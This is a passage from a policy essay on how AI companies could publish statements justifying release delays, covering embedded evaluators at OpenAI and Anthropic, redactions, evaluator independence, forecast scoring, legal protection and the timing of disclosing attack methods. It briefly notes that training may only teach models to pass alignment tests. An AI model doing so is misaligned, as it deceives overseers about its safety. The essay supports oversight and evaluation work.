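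| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The restriction on Transluce matters most here because a finished model that OpenAI is holding back is an internal-only model. Transluce could not tell the public how that model had performed before or after the delay. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the evidence would at least reach people who can halt a release. Transluce could publish results on the model once OpenAI released it, but anyone judging the delay while it was happening would have to rely on OpenAI.

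Redactions could affect a statement, as they did METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and explain where redactions mattered. Similarly, METR might confirm that the risk of theft had fallen by 0 to 3 percentage points without being able to show why.

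That would be better than the company's word alone, but readers would have to trust METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that people are too quick to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors can copy what works and outside scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator.

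In her view, the test results in a delay statement are worth more than a signature under the risk estimate. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point when she told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

The evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire seems closer to a contractor, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned that down, but a company that OpenAI might later buy is a poor choice to attest OpenAI's statements.

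Several safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo won the right to explain the limits of its work in public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Every evaluator who signs a delay statement should have at least that right.

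### False precision and self-serving estimates

A company's estimate that a delay cut the risk of harm from 4% to 2% looks much more certain than it is. Publishing the evaluators' range of 0 to 3 percentage points next to it shows that uncertainty, including the possibility that the delay achieved nothing. Saying who made each estimate also keeps newspapers from repeating the company's figure as fact.

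Companies may still exaggerate the danger they avoided, as the developers of forest projects seem to have done, although a very high estimate would draw scrutiny. If Anthropic wrote that starting in November would have carried a 30% risk of theft, people would ask why it had planned to start then and whether its existing models were safe. A moderately inflated estimate would attract less attention. The company should therefore give its first estimate to an evaluator before the work begins and use the same method for the second.

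Readers could also learn whose estimates to trust by scoring forecasts of more common events. One standard score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If a company forecasts a 20% chance of a serious incident in the next six months and there isn't one, the forecast scores 0.04. A 60% forecast would have scored 0.36, which is worse. After twenty such forecasts, a habit of exaggerating would start to show. Scoring can't test an estimate of 1 in 10,000, because the event almost certainly won't happen whether the estimate is right or off by a factor of ten.

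### Lawsuits and attackers

Publishing the statement would add to the legal risks described earlier, because anyone harmed by an earlier model could cite the 25 serious faults in court.

Aviation deals with a similar problem by giving people some protection when they report mistakes. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. Lawmakers could similarly protect good-faith risk estimates in delay statements, because without any protection companies will probably leave out the most useful entries or write them vaguely. They should not protect the underlying test results, because a hospital that suffers an attack may need them to prove its case.

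Attackers could also read the statement. The result "1 of 20 attempts succeeded" is of little use to them, but a description of the successful attempt could show them how to steal the weights. Evaluators can publish the number and keep the method private until the company has fixed the fault. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. That is reasonable if there is a deadline, because otherwise a company could postpone an embarrassing finding until nobody was interested in it. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give software companies 90 days.

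Safety researchers sometimes need a longer exception, because some weaknesses in a model have no known fix and details of how the model helps with biological weapons should never be public. The statement can report that an evaluator has seen such a result and whether the result improved.

### Dollars or physical measures

Estimating how much a delay reduced the chance of catastrophe could mislead people more than giving no number. Readers may remember "the delay cut the risk by 1 in 10,000" and forget that it was a guess. Managers could then use that number in a rigorous-looking calculation to reject the next delay. Even with decades of failure data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff thought their calculation had missed important reasons for installing filters.

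The time cost of a delay will be in the news whether or not anyone publishes the harm it may have prevented. A board that sees a cost of "$24 billion" next to a paragraph about higher safety standards may give the paragraph too little weight. The statement therefore needs some numbers, but not a dollar value for an averted catastrophe or even its probability. It can count successful attacks, unfixed faults and dangerous answers, which are easier to check, and use prose for the questions that nobody can yet quantify.

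Readers who want a dollar figure can calculate how much damage a theft would have to do to justify the delay. If the delay cut the chance of theft by 2 percentage points, it made up for its $4.1 billion time cost as long as a theft would have done at least $205 billion of damage to the company and everyone else. Adding the $8.1 billion that users might lose by waiting, from the earlier example, raises the threshold to $610 billion. If the delay cut the chance by only half a point, the threshold with users' losses included is about $2.4 trillion.

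Someone who thinks thieves would mostly use the weights to sell cheap chatbots would conclude that the delay cost too much, while someone who thinks they might build biological weapons would probably approve of it. Neither has to accept the company's opinion about how bad a theft would be. The calculation leaves out any benefit from better alignment, so a delay that falls short of the threshold on security alone could still have been worthwhile.
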